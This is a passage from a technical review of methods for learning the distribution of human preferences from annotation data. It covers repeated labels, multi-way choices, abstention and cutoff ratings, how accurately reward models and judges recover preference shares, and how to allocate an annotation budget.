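To estimate V, they train a second model on pairs of comparisons that the same person labelled. It predicts the probability that the person chooses A in both. They then give the model two copies of the same comparison to get a prediction J₁, and swap the two responses in the second copy to get a prediction J₂. J₁ estimates the average of q² and J₂ the average of q(1 − q), so their sum estimates the share. The variance of q is therefore J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)². Dividing by the squared slope of σ at d converts this into an estimate of V.

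The correction works well when people differ moderately. If two equal groups choose A with probabilities of 2/3 + 0.1 and 2/3 − 0.1, the uncorrected formula gives an average reward difference of 0.693, while the corrected one gives 0.729, which matches the true value to three decimal places. If the probabilities are 2/3 + 0.3 and 2/3 − 0.3, the true average is 1.41, but the approximation fails because no positive value of d makes the corrected formula produce a share of 2/3.

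The method predicts how an annotator would answer a repeated comparison instead of collecting the repeat, since the joint model's data may never include anyone answering the same comparison twice. This avoids memory effects but relies on pooling. If an annotator reacts to one response in an unusual way that doesn't show up in similar comparisons, the model will treat that reaction as noise.

Shirali and colleagues also consider much richer data, in which a member of every type labels every comparison. Under Bradley–Terry, the average reward can then be recovered exactly from the comparisons on which all types agree. In the example with probabilities of 97% and 37%, both groups choose A 35.4% of the time and both choose B 2.1% of the time, so the odds are 16.8 to 1. The logarithm of these odds, divided by the number of groups, gives an average reward difference of 1.41 between A and B. But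 this method discards the 62% of comparisons on which the groups disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this form that trains the language model directly must also discard disagreements to find the right answer.

An experiment tested the unanimous-label method on HH prompts with three simulated types, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained this way agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test comparisons, up from 89.6% for ordinary training. However, the experiment redrew each comparison's labels until the three types agreed, so the method didn't lose any comparisons, whereas a developer with real annotators would lose some.

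### Choosing among three responses

If the developer can't link a person's answers, a different question may help. Return to the population where half the people have a weight of β on length and half have −β. Offer them a short, a medium and a long response, each one unit apart. Under the logistic formula for three options, everyone chooses the medium response with probability

1 / (e^β + 1 + e^(−β))

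The share choosing the medium response is 33% if β = 0, 24% if β = 1 and under 1% if β = 5, so it identifies β, which binary choices couldn't.

Chidambaram and colleagues base their general result on a theorem from econometrics, which Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) proved in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*. One choice per person determines the whole distribution of weights under these conditions:

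- Each person chooses a response with probability proportional to exp(θ · x), where θ is the person's vector of weights and x describes the response.
- There are at least three responses to choose from.
- The features of each response can take every value in some region around zero.
- People's weights are independent of the responses they see.
- The distribution of weights has finite moments that don't grow too quickly. Writing m_l for the average of the l-th power of the length of θ, the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite. Normal distributions satisfy this.

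Only small differences between responses are necessary, unlike in Gautier and Kitamura's method. To see why small differences suffice, suppose one response has a utility of u to some person and its alternatives have a utility of zero. When u is small, the probabilities of choosing it are approximately

with one alternative: 1/2 + u/4

with two alternatives: 1/3 + 2u/9 + u²/27

The first formula has no u² term, so averaging it over people reveals nothing about the spread of u. The second does, and higher-order terms reveal the higher moments. (A two-way choice would also have a u² term if one response had a known advantage that everyone valued equally, which is similar to the shared preference for accuracy in the previous section.)

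The factor of 1/27 comes from the logistic formula, so the inference depends on people choosing as that formula predicts. Suppose nobody cares about length, and people choose between one long response and two nearly identical short ones. They might first toss a coin between long and short, then toss again between the two short responses if needed. The long response would get half the choices. Under the logistic formula, an indifferent person chooses it only a third of the time, so fitting the formula would wrongly suggest that half the population strongly prefers long responses and the other half short ones. Linked answers to two binary comparisons would show no such division.

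Chidambaram and colleagues also tried three-way choices in their simulation where two of the three types are exact opposites. EM-DPO's average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 60.1%, still far below the 74.8% achieved by models trained with the types known. Accuracy on the two opposite types rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% each, while accuracy on the third type fell slightly. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in each answer, since choosing one response from three ranks it above two others.

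Community Alignment already asks people to choose the best of four responses, so it meets the condition on the number of options. This doesn't guarantee that its responses vary enough in features that capture what people care about.

### Reporting how strongly one prefers a response

In a binary comparison, exactly one of any two opposite types chooses A, but both can say no when asked whether they *strongly* prefer A. Suppose A is one unit longer than B and otherwise identical, and people report a strong preference for a response if its utility is at least half a unit higher. Then, in the two populations from before, 40% of population 1 strongly prefers A, compared with 25% of population 2.

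Ge and colleagues prove that one such answer per person identifies the whole type distribution for almost every threshold between 0 and 1. At a few exceptional thresholds, some of the moments cannot be identified, although the first two always can. Estimates can be very unstable near an exceptional threshold, and they leave open how many people the method needs. The method also requires comparisons where both the size and direction of the difference between responses are known, because doubling the difference could turn a mild preference into a strong one.

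The main difficulty is that people may use the word "strongly" differently. If three in eight of the people in population 1 who want longer responses never use it, only 25% will report a strong preference, as in population 2. This is a reasonable worry, because people used the rating scale differently in Raj's results on PRISM.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose defining graded labels in the annotation instructions. They would tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population prefers the response. Training then uses 0.75 as the target in the log loss, and 0.5 for "same". They point out that developers often waste graded labels. Meta's Llama team collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, but merged the top two in training and discarded the rest.

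This version recovers preference shares rather than types. It assumes only that the average label equals the true share, which is demanding when annotators have to guess what other people think. If this holds, each label is more informative than a binary choice. When the true share is 0.80, for instance, 60% of annotators might answer 1 and 40% might answer 0.5. The variance of one label is then 0.06, compared with 0.16 for binary labels. But the spread of the guesses doesn't show how people divide, because everyone might correctly answer "slightly better" about a response that a quarter of them dislike.

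### Letting people abstain

Letting people abstain shows directly how often they have no preference. If 70% choose A in a forced choice, but 58% choose A, 18% choose B and 24% abstain when they have the option, the developer no longer has to guess how many of the 70% actually wanted A. Allowing abstention also removes the error that arises when people with no preference favour the longer response because they must choose.

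Abstentions alone don't reveal lasting disagreement, because the same people might abstain every time or everyone might abstain sometimes. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats and abstentions together determine the overall preference, the lasting disagreement and the frequency of non-binary responses. In their simulations, repeats identified the comparisons that called for personalization but couldn't reliably identify those where many people had no preference. Abstentions did the reverse, and only the combination identified all three kinds of comparison.

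Abstentions can be more informative if people abstain only when the two responses are nearly equal in utility. Choosing A then means that A's utility advantage exceeds a threshold, so Ge and colleagues' result for strong preferences applies, and one answer per person can identify the type distribution.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes two reasons people may abstain, indifference and conflict. Someone may not care whether a runaway trolley spares an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but care enormously whether it spares their mother or a thousand strangers and still be unable to choose. A developer can safely pick either response in the first case but not in the second, so separate buttons for "no difference" and "can't decide" may be worth offering. In Flanigan and Si's simulations of learning one person's preferences, letting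 the person report indecision greatly reduced the number of questions needed, even when a single option covered both reasons.

### Rating responses against two cutoffs

The last kind of extra data is ratings of individual responses rather than comparisons. The model in the section on pooling gave each response a normal distribution of scores, but doubling every mean and standard deviation left all the predicted shares unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that two yes-or-no ratings of each response remove this ambiguity. One rating records whether the response's score is above a lower cutoff c₁, and the other records whether it is above a higher cutoff c₂. The cutoffs might stand for "acceptable" and "good".

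Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard normal curve that correspond to the probabilities of passing each cutoff. The standard deviation s and mean r of the response's scores are then

s = (c₂ − c₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = c₁ + s z₁

With the cutoffs at 0 and 1, a response that 84% of people find acceptable and 50% find good has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. A response that 69% find acceptable and 50% find good has z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0, so its mean is still 1 but its standard deviation is 2. The two responses are equally good on average, but people's scores vary more for the second.

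The result depends on assuming a normal distribution. Suppose 48% of people think a response is good, 4% think it is only acceptable, and 48% think it is neither. The formula gives a standard deviation about ten times the distance between the cutoffs. This correctly indicates a deep division, but it is the spread of a single wide bell curve, and the population may instead consist of two camps just outside the cutoffs. The estimated spread also includes response noise, because a single rating can't show whether the person would give it again.

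In their experiments, Fang and colleagues combined real annotators' vote fractions with cutoff ratings from existing reward models or language-model judges. A reward model trained on MultiPref with ratings from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it was slightly less accurate than the Bradley–Terry model (58.2% compared with 59.3%). The gain on RewardBench may therefore come from the judge's knowledge of quality rather than a better estimate of how people differ.

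These ratings don't contain the information about people that the theorem requires. The judge gives each response one overall score, and the two labels record only which cutoffs that score passes. Variation in the labels reflects how well the reward model can predict the judge. To learn how people's opinions of a response vary, a developer would have to collect ratings from randomly chosen people.

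## How well models recover measured preference shares

Repeated labels also let a developer check a model's estimates. If ten people label a comparison that the model hasn't seen, the developer can compare the fraction who chose A with the predicted share. For comparisons of chatbot responses, models' predictions have mostly been poor so far, but training on single labels explains less of this than one might expect.

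### How to measure the error

Researchers use several measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Groups comparisons with similar predictions, then compares each group's average prediction with its label rate | Differences between shares within a group |
| Squared or absolute distance | Compares the prediction with the vote fraction on each comparison | Nothing systematic, but it includes chance variation in the votes |
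| Variance correlation | Correlates the predicted p(1 − p) with the observed one across comparisons | Which response people prefer, and the size of the gap |
| AUROC for divided comparisons | Gives the probability that the model ranks a divided comparison as more contested than an agreed one (0.5 is chance) | The predicted share itself |

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses both distance and variance correlation because a model that predicts 0.2 when the share is 0.8 has the correct variance even though it reverses the preference.

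Measuring shares from a finite number of votes adds error to a model's score. The added squared error is the average of p(1 − p)/n, from Halpern and colleagues' result, where p is the true share and n is the number of annotators per comparison. The sampling error also lowers correlations. The table gives the scores of a model that predicts every true share exactly, if the true shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

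| Annotators per comparison | Typical gap between true share and votes (root mean square) | Variance correlation of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 points | 0.32 |
| 4 | 20 points | 0.53 |
| 10 | 13 points | 0.76 |
| 25 | 8 points | 0.89 |

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on how AI agents handle sensitive information, is at the bottom of this range, with a median of two annotators per prompt.

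Squared error measured against the vote fraction v includes chance variation from having only n labels per comparison. A developer can remove this part by subtracting the average of v(1 − v)/(n − 1) over comparisons. This term is on average equal to p(1 − p)/n, the variance of v when the true population share is p, so the subtraction leaves an unbiased estimate of the model's own squared error. The correction works with as few as two labels per comparison.

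Average majorities are also hard to interpret, because a small group of annotators can produce a sizeable majority by chance. Halpern and colleagues report that the majority option received an average of 63% of the votes in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in OpenAI's summarization data. If every annotator tossed a coin, the larger side would still average 69% with MultiPref's four annotators per comparison, 75% with HelpSteer2's three and about 65% with the summarization data's seven or eight. Only the summarization figure is clearly higher than chance would give. MultiPref's is lower, presumably because of how the calculation treated ties.

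### Why annotators divide

*Diverging Preferences* is the most detailed study of comparisons on which annotators disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations behind MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of about 10,000 comparisons, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of about 12,000. MultiPref's annotators chose a response or a tie and said whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

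They called a comparison divided if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. They read samples of the divided comparisons and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, allowing several causes per comparison.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
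|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model says it is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
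| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The frequencies are rough. The researchers developed the categories on 100 examples from each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 more from each with moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect). Still, length alone came up about twice as often as errors, which is hard to reconcile with the view that dissenting annotators are mostly mistaken.

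The analysis can't show whether most of the disagreement is lasting, because it includes no repeat judgments by the same annotator from either dataset. When one answer has 356 words and the other 53, a reader could reasonably conclude that length divided the annotators, but the same annotators might have chosen differently a week later.

### Reward models on agreed and divided comparisons

Zhang and colleagues next trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They trained one version on the majority's choice and another on every annotator's label separately. The second method should, in theory, recover preference shares. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher.

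| How annotators answered | MultiPref, majority / all labels | HelpSteer2, majority / all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% / 66.9% | 75.1% / 71.8% |
| Most called it a tie | 66.3% / 58.0% | 67.3% / 63.1% |
| Divided | 79.8% / 66.3% | 72.2% / 67.8% |
| Divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% / 69.0% | 73.1% / 69.4% |

Training on all labels made the models less confident everywhere, but it barely helped them distinguish comparisons annotators agreed on from those they disagreed on. On MultiPref, the model was most confident about the comparisons where annotators felt strongly in opposite directions. The gap between two responses' scores seems to reflect how much the responses differ more than how much people agree about them. For example, a long answer and a short one get very different scores even if annotators are evenly split between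 them.

The Bradley–Terry models were slightly worse than guessing at identifying comparisons on which preferences were divided. Their AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49 when a small score gap was used as the sign of division.

Four votes are a crude test, however. If 80% of people preferred one response in every comparison, four annotators would all agree on 41% of comparisons by chance, and a perfect model would predict 80% whether or not they agreed. Even when shares vary, the AUROC can't reach 1. If half the comparisons split people 95–5 and the other half 60–40, a perfect model would score about 0.83, because four annotators sometimes disagree on a 95–5 comparison and sometimes all agree on a 60–40 one.

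Another kind of reward model did better, so the two groups do differ in ways that a model can learn. Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues gave each response a normal distribution of scores, but they trained their model on the full range of answers. They treated a score difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. The model learned to match the proportions in which annotators gave these answers.

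| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref / HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref / HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 / 0.489 | 64.8% / 67.8% |
| Normal scores, trained on choices only | 0.549 / 0.573 | 53.3% / 57.4% |
| Normal scores, trained on ties and strengths too | 0.615 / 0.582 | 66.4% / 68.4% |
| Distribution over the five possible ratings | – / 0.648 | – / 65.9% |

With choices alone, using a distribution of scores improved detection slightly but greatly reduced accuracy. Adding ties and preference strengths restored the accuracy and, on MultiPref, improved detection further. The richer answers may therefore matter as much as the form of the model. An AUROC of about 0.6 is useful for picking out the most contested prompts from a large collection, but it is far too low to trust for any one comparison.

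The researchers used their model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades responses to real user requests. They read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21, some responses complied and others refused, and the grader favoured the complying response every time. A similar language-model judge picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref comparisons where annotators disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed, so a developer can't use its confidence to find contested prompts.

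### Single labels against repeated labels

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, compared training on single and repeated labels at the same label cost. They wanted a language-model judge that reads two responses and writes down the probability that people prefer B. They trained two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, in two ways:

- **Repeated labels:** 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to write the vote fraction, such as 0.7.
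- **Single labels:** 50,000 comparisons with one label each. The model wrote a probability p, and reinforcement learning rewarded it with 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the label was B and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is highest when p equals the true share. A second version used a logarithmic reward with the same property.

They then measured the squared distance from the vote fraction on about 1,000 new comparisons with ten labels each.

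| Method | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No training, stated probability | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| No training, one rescaling factor fitted | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Repeated labels | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Repeated labels, with written reasoning | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Single labels, squared reward | **0.076** | **0.089** |
| Single labels, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |

Training on single labels with the squared reward gave an error about a fifth lower than plain fine-tuning on repeated labels. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model seeing ten times as many different prompts, which outweighed the noise in each label.

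That explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the training method along with the data. Supervised fine-tuning rewards only the exact digits, so if the target is 0.7, writing 0.6 is as wrong as writing 0.1, while the squared reward gives credit for coming close. The choice of reward also made a large difference by itself. On Qwen, single labels with the logarithmic reward did worse than either version with repeated labels. Isolating the effect of the data would require also using the squared reward on the 5,000 comparisons.

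Temperature scaling makes the judge's existing preference for A or B more or less extreme by a single factor. On Gemma, this helped more than fine-tuning on 50,000 repeated labels. The rescaled judge also had a slightly lower calibration error than the best trained model (0.083 compared with 0.088), but its estimates were further from the individual vote fractions, so a developer who looked only at calibration would have chosen the less accurate model.

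Even the best model, Gemma, is not especially accurate. Measuring each share from ten votes adds at most 0.025 to the squared error, so Gemma's own error was between 0.051 and 0.076, a typical miss of 23 to 28 percentage points. Some of this error came from the order in which the responses were presented. The model's probabilities before and after swapping the responses should have added up to 1, but they were off by 0.10 on average (down from 0.22 before training).

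The main limitation is that the labels came from a model instead of people. Li and colleagues asked Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash to judge each comparison while playing a randomly chosen persona. The experiment shows that single labels can recover the preference shares of a simulated population, but real people may disagree in less regular ways. The only test against human labels used 1,000 comparisons, each labeled by three experts, and measured how often the model agreed with the majority, not how close it came to the preference share. Gemma agreed with the experts 73.2% of the time after training on single labels and 72.5% after training on repeated labels with reasoning, so the advantage of single labels nearly disappeared.

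### Predicting disagreement without training on it

Developers could avoid collecting repeated labels if a language model could predict how people would divide. Ni and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random comparisons from HelpSteer2 and on posts that several people had labelled for hate speech or emotion. They asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters what proportion of annotators would give each answer.

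On HelpSteer2, the best variance correlation was 0.23. This is weak, but better than it looks, because even a perfect model might reach only 0.53 to 0.60 with four or five annotators. The closest predictions missed the vote fraction by 23 points on average. The models tested were from early 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. Larger models tended to do better in these tests, although the gain was smaller for predicting disagreement than for predicting the majority's answer.

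In 95% of otherwise identical tests, asking a model for a proportion gave a better variance correlation than sampling ten answers and counting them. Padmakumar and colleagues had used the sampling approach to fill in missing judgments. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models where annotators were deeply divided. Ni and colleagues examined a sample of these models' written reasoning and found that it usually included the assumption that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way.

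Training on human vote fractions gave mixed results. For hate speech, a small fine-tuned model reached a variance correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best untrained model. For HelpSteer2, two small fine-tuned models reached 0.00 and 0.02. On the most divided HelpSteer2 comparisons, their predictions missed the vote fraction by 9 and 11 points, which is about as accurate as always predicting 50%, since that misses by exactly 10 points if five people split three to two. The models had probably learned to predict values close to 50%.

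The contrast with hate speech suggests that pooling works when the text shows what people will disagree about. A slur or an ambiguous joke is visible in a short post. To predict a split over two long answers, a model has to detect how they differ and estimate how many people care about each difference.

Collecting more labels per comparison makes contested cases easier to study. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 labels on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They compared the average human preference with scores from language models, reward models and language-model judges. The correlation fell substantially for all three on the pairs that divided people most.

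Part of that drop is a statistical effect. Average preferences on contested pairs are all close to neutral, which leaves less variation to predict. If a model's correlation on all pairs were 0.50 and average preferences varied half as much on the contested pairs, the correlation there would be only 0.28, even if the model's errors were no larger. A better test would compare the predicted and measured shares directly, which is possible with 25 votes per pair.

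*OSCAR* (2026) gives a more recent figure, though for a coarser task. It uses a language model's judgments to give each candidate in a ranking one overall score, then fits two parameters to human votes to turn score differences into probabilities. On new prompts, the log loss was about 0.56, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. A model that correctly predicted a 75–25 split on every comparison would have the same loss, but so could a less accurate model if people agreed more on the comparisons. Log loss on individual votes therefore shows that the probabilities are informative, but doesn't measure how close they are to the true shares.

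Another approach is to predict each annotator's answer and add up the predictions. The competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) used the same four datasets to score predictions of the label distribution and predictions of each identified annotator's answer. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed a language model examples of each annotator's work and found that the combined predictions gave competitive distributions. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that adding annotator identifiers brought fine-tuned models closer to the real distribution on texts that annotators disagreed about. Both results concern judgments of texts, but the gains from annotator-specific models have been small for choices between chatbot responses.

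### How often people contradict themselves

Vote fractions combine lasting disagreement with response noise, no matter how many votes they include. The best direct measurement of this noise for chatbot responses comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Its participants chose between two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which used stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

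Participants preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better (34 of 46) and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better (17 of 29). With so few comparisons, this difference could be chance, and the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. That range could be wider still because only ten people took part.

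The remaining 32% were not all reversals, since people could answer "about the same" the second time. The self-contradiction rate would be 32% if they had all been reversals, and 16% if they had all been ties and people with no preference choose at random when forced. Two strangers disagree at most half the time, which happens when a comparison is evenly split. On such a comparison, lasting disagreement would account for between 36% and 68% of the variation in labels, and it would account for less where the majority is clearer. These estimates are only illustrative, because each participant judged personal queries that nobody else answered.

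These rates cast doubt on methods that use consistency to measure effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a scheme in which a company mixes duplicates into an annotator's work and bases pay on how often the two answers match. It assumes that a fully committed annotator will rarely contradict an earlier answer. But participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed about a third of their choices, even though they were judging answers to their own questions.

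Evidence from ratings points the same way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that annotators' inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, leans systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points out of 100. The measured share therefore depends considerably on whose labels the researcher keeps. The removed annotators may also have had different views, in which case removing them changed the population as well as reducing the noise.

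Changed answers aren't always random. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated how subjective 250 texts were, then rated them again later. Each person's two sets of ratings correlated only moderately, but the second time, the annotators agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with their own earlier ratings. Independent random changes wouldn't produce this pattern, so the annotators had probably come to understand the scale in a similar way. The formula for separating noise from lasting disagreement would wrongly count that change as noise.

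### Where the failures come from

Single labels don't appear to be the main obstacle to recovering preference shares. The Bradley–Terry models in *Diverging Preferences* were trained on every annotator's label and still couldn't distinguish comparisons where annotators agreed from those where they were divided, while the judges in *Judging with Confidence* learned more from single labels than from repeated ones. In both cases, repeated labels were essential for measuring the models' errors.

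The model and the answers it learns from matter more. With two responses per prompt, a flexible Bradley–Terry model could in principle match any share, so its form doesn't make the failure inevitable. But about 10,000 comparisons may be too few for it to learn which large differences between responses will divide people, and binary choices carry little information about this. Ties and strengths of preference provided some of the missing information.

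Testing a model on annotators' votes also can't show whether it is right about anyone else's preferences. This limitation is most severe for the simulated annotators in *Judging with Confidence*.

Models sometimes fail to recover preferences because of the comparisons they are trained on. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had a judge model relabel PRISM's comparisons according to a single set of values, such as traditional ones. Fine-tuning on these labels hardly moved a model towards those values, because the responses in each comparison were too alike. When they instead asked one model to write four responses reflecting diverse values, fine-tuned models beat the original in roughly 70–90% of tests. They built Community Alignment with the same technique, so its comparisons are more likely to reveal real disagreements.

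Community Alignment could also be used for the most informative experiment. A researcher could hold out the prompts with ten or more annotators, train a model on one randomly chosen human label for each remaining prompt, and compare the predicted shares with the measured ones on the held-out prompts. Training a second model with the same method and the same total number of labels, but using every label for each prompt, would show how much accuracy is lost with single human labels. *Judging with Confidence* reports the most similar experiment, but it used simulated people and two different training methods.

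## How to divide an annotation budget

Researchers disagree about how to spend a fixed number of labels. Some recommend labelling as many comparisons as possible once each, while others recommend collecting dozens of labels on each of a few comparisons. Much of the disagreement comes from the studies having different targets.

The target that needs the most labels is the preference share of a particular comparison, measured directly. With n labels from different people, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so measuring a share near 50% with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 labels. Doing this for 12,000 comparisons would take 1.2 million labels, and a budget of 12,000 labels would cover only 120 comparisons.

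Collecting one label per comparison and shrinking each estimate towards the average doesn't help much. Suppose the share of people who prefer the longer response follows a Beta(3, 2) distribution across comparisons, with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 20 points. After one label, the best estimate is 67% or 50%, depending on which response the annotator chose. Its typical error is 18 points, compared with 20 points for guessing 60% every time. Useful estimates for all 12,000 comparisons therefore have to come from a model that pools information across them.

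### The average over a dataset

A developer may only want to know how often people prefer the longer response on average. With N randomly chosen comparisons and m labels on each, the variance of the estimated average is

between/N + within/(N × m)

where "between" is the variance of the shares across comparisons and "within" is the average of p(1 − p). If preparing a comparison costs C and each label costs c, the total cost is N(C + mc). Multiplying the variance by the cost removes N:

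(between + within/m) × (C + mc)

The terms that depend on m are m × c × between and C × within/m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √[(C/c) × (within/between)]

In the example, the between-comparison variance is 0.04 and the within-comparison variance is 0.20, a ratio of 5.

| Cost of preparing a comparison | Value of the formula | Best number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a label | 0.7 | 1 |
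| The same as a label | 2.2 | 2 |
| Ten labels | 7.1 | 7 |

If comparisons cost almost nothing, collecting one label per comparison is always best. With 12,000 labels, each from a different person, the standard error of the average is 0.0045 for one label on each of 12,000 comparisons and 0.0071 for ten labels on each of 1,200 comparisons. The ten-label design would need 2.5 times as many labels to match the single-label design.

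Only the ratio of the two prices matters. If everyone earns $20 an hour, WebGPT's ten-minute comparisons would cost $3.33 per label, or $40,000 for 12,000 labels, while the same number of one-minute judgments would cost $4,000. A language model can usually write two responses for far less than either price per label, so the rule favours one label per comparison. The rule can favour more labels when people have to write the prompts. If an expert spends five minutes on each prompt and annotators take one minute per label, the formula gives √(5 × 5) = 5 labels per comparison.

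### The spread of shares

Estimating how much shares vary across comparisons takes at least two labels on each, but two isn't the most efficient number. Write d for the difference between a comparison's share and the average share, and v for p(1 − p). If a developer has B labels and puts m on each comparison, the variance of the estimated spread is approximately

[m × variance of d² + 4 × average of d²v + 2 × average of v²/(m − 1)] / B

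The first term grows with m because the developer sees fewer comparisons. The last term shrinks because more labels on each comparison give more pairs of labels to compare. For the Beta(3, 2) distribution, the best compromise is about seven labels per comparison.

| Target | Best labels per comparison | Precision with 12,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average share | 1 | Standard error of 0.0045 |
| Standard deviation of shares | About 7 | Standard error of 0.005 (0.008 with two labels each) |
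| Individual shares, measured directly | 100 for a standard error of 0.05 | 120 comparisons |

Five to ten labels per comparison are almost as good as seven for estimating the spread. These figures assume that comparisons are free and that no annotator labels more than one.

A developer who wants to rank comparisons by their shares needs more. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, chooses its number of raters by setting a target for reliability, the fraction of the variation in average ratings that reflects real differences between drawings. If two raters' scores for the same drawing have correlation ρ, a reliability of 0.75 takes

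k = 3(1 − ρ)/ρ

raters, rounded up. In the length example, two people's labels on the same comparison have a correlation of 0.04/0.24, or one sixth, so the formula gives 15 labels per comparison.

### Labels for training a model

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, study a different choice, how to use repeated labels after collecting them. They compare a classifier trained on every label with one trained on each item's majority vote. Their model has n items with m labels each, and all annotators apply the same underlying linear rule with noise.

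Suppose the classifier has the right form and a budget of B labels is split evenly across n items, with m labels each. With raw labels, the variance of the learned rule's direction is proportional to 1/(nm) = 1/B, so dividing the labels differently makes no difference. With majority votes, the variance is proportional to 1/(n√m) = √m/B, which grows with the number of labels per item, so taking votes among ten people wastes roughly two thirds of the labels.

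Majority votes also make the predictions too extreme. If 70% of people prefer A, a majority of nine annotators will choose A about 90% of the time, and a classifier trained on such votes learns to predict 90%. Cheng and colleagues found that training on majority votes gave uncalibrated predictions and more classification errors on two real datasets and a third that was partly simulated.

They also find that majority votes have an advantage when the classifier has the wrong form. Adding raw labels to the same items eventually stops improving the direction of the learned rule, while majority votes continue to improve it slowly. This helps a developer predict which response most people prefer, but it doesn't correct the estimated preference shares. For a fixed total number of labels, both methods' rates again favour more items over more labels per item.

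Repeated annotation can be more useful when labels are noisier. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples became more valuable than labelling new ones as the errors increased. This agrees with Khetan and colleagues' bound, which favours repetition when annotators are less than about 82.5% accurate. Both results concern correct answers rather than preference shares.

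In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) measured how quickly extra labels stop helping when a classifier must predict the whole distribution of labels. The data had 100 labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs, where annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained classifiers on random subsets of those labels. About ten labels per item achieved 87–95% of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but predicting which items people disagreed about most took 20 to 50 labels per item.

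The training set stayed at 2,179 items throughout, so 50 labels per item cost five times as much as 10. The smallest number tested was three labels per item. The experiment therefore shows when to stop adding labels to a fixed set of items, but it doesn't compare adding labels to existing items with labeling new ones.

For preference shares, the closest equal-budget test is still the simulation by Li and colleagues described in the previous section. Single labels did better in that test under a squared-error reward, but the training methods also differed.

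### Labels for comparing two models

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two classifiers. They conjecture that this also holds for small budgets, and a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, margin and label quality found no exception.

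The intuition comes from comparing signal with noise. Suppose that each annotator gives the correct label with probability q. Taking a majority of three raises the expected gap between the two classifiers' measured accuracies by a factor of

1 + 2q(1 − q)

which is 1.42 when q = 0.7 and never exceeds 1.5. Spending the same labels on three times as many items reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or 1.73, so it helps more.

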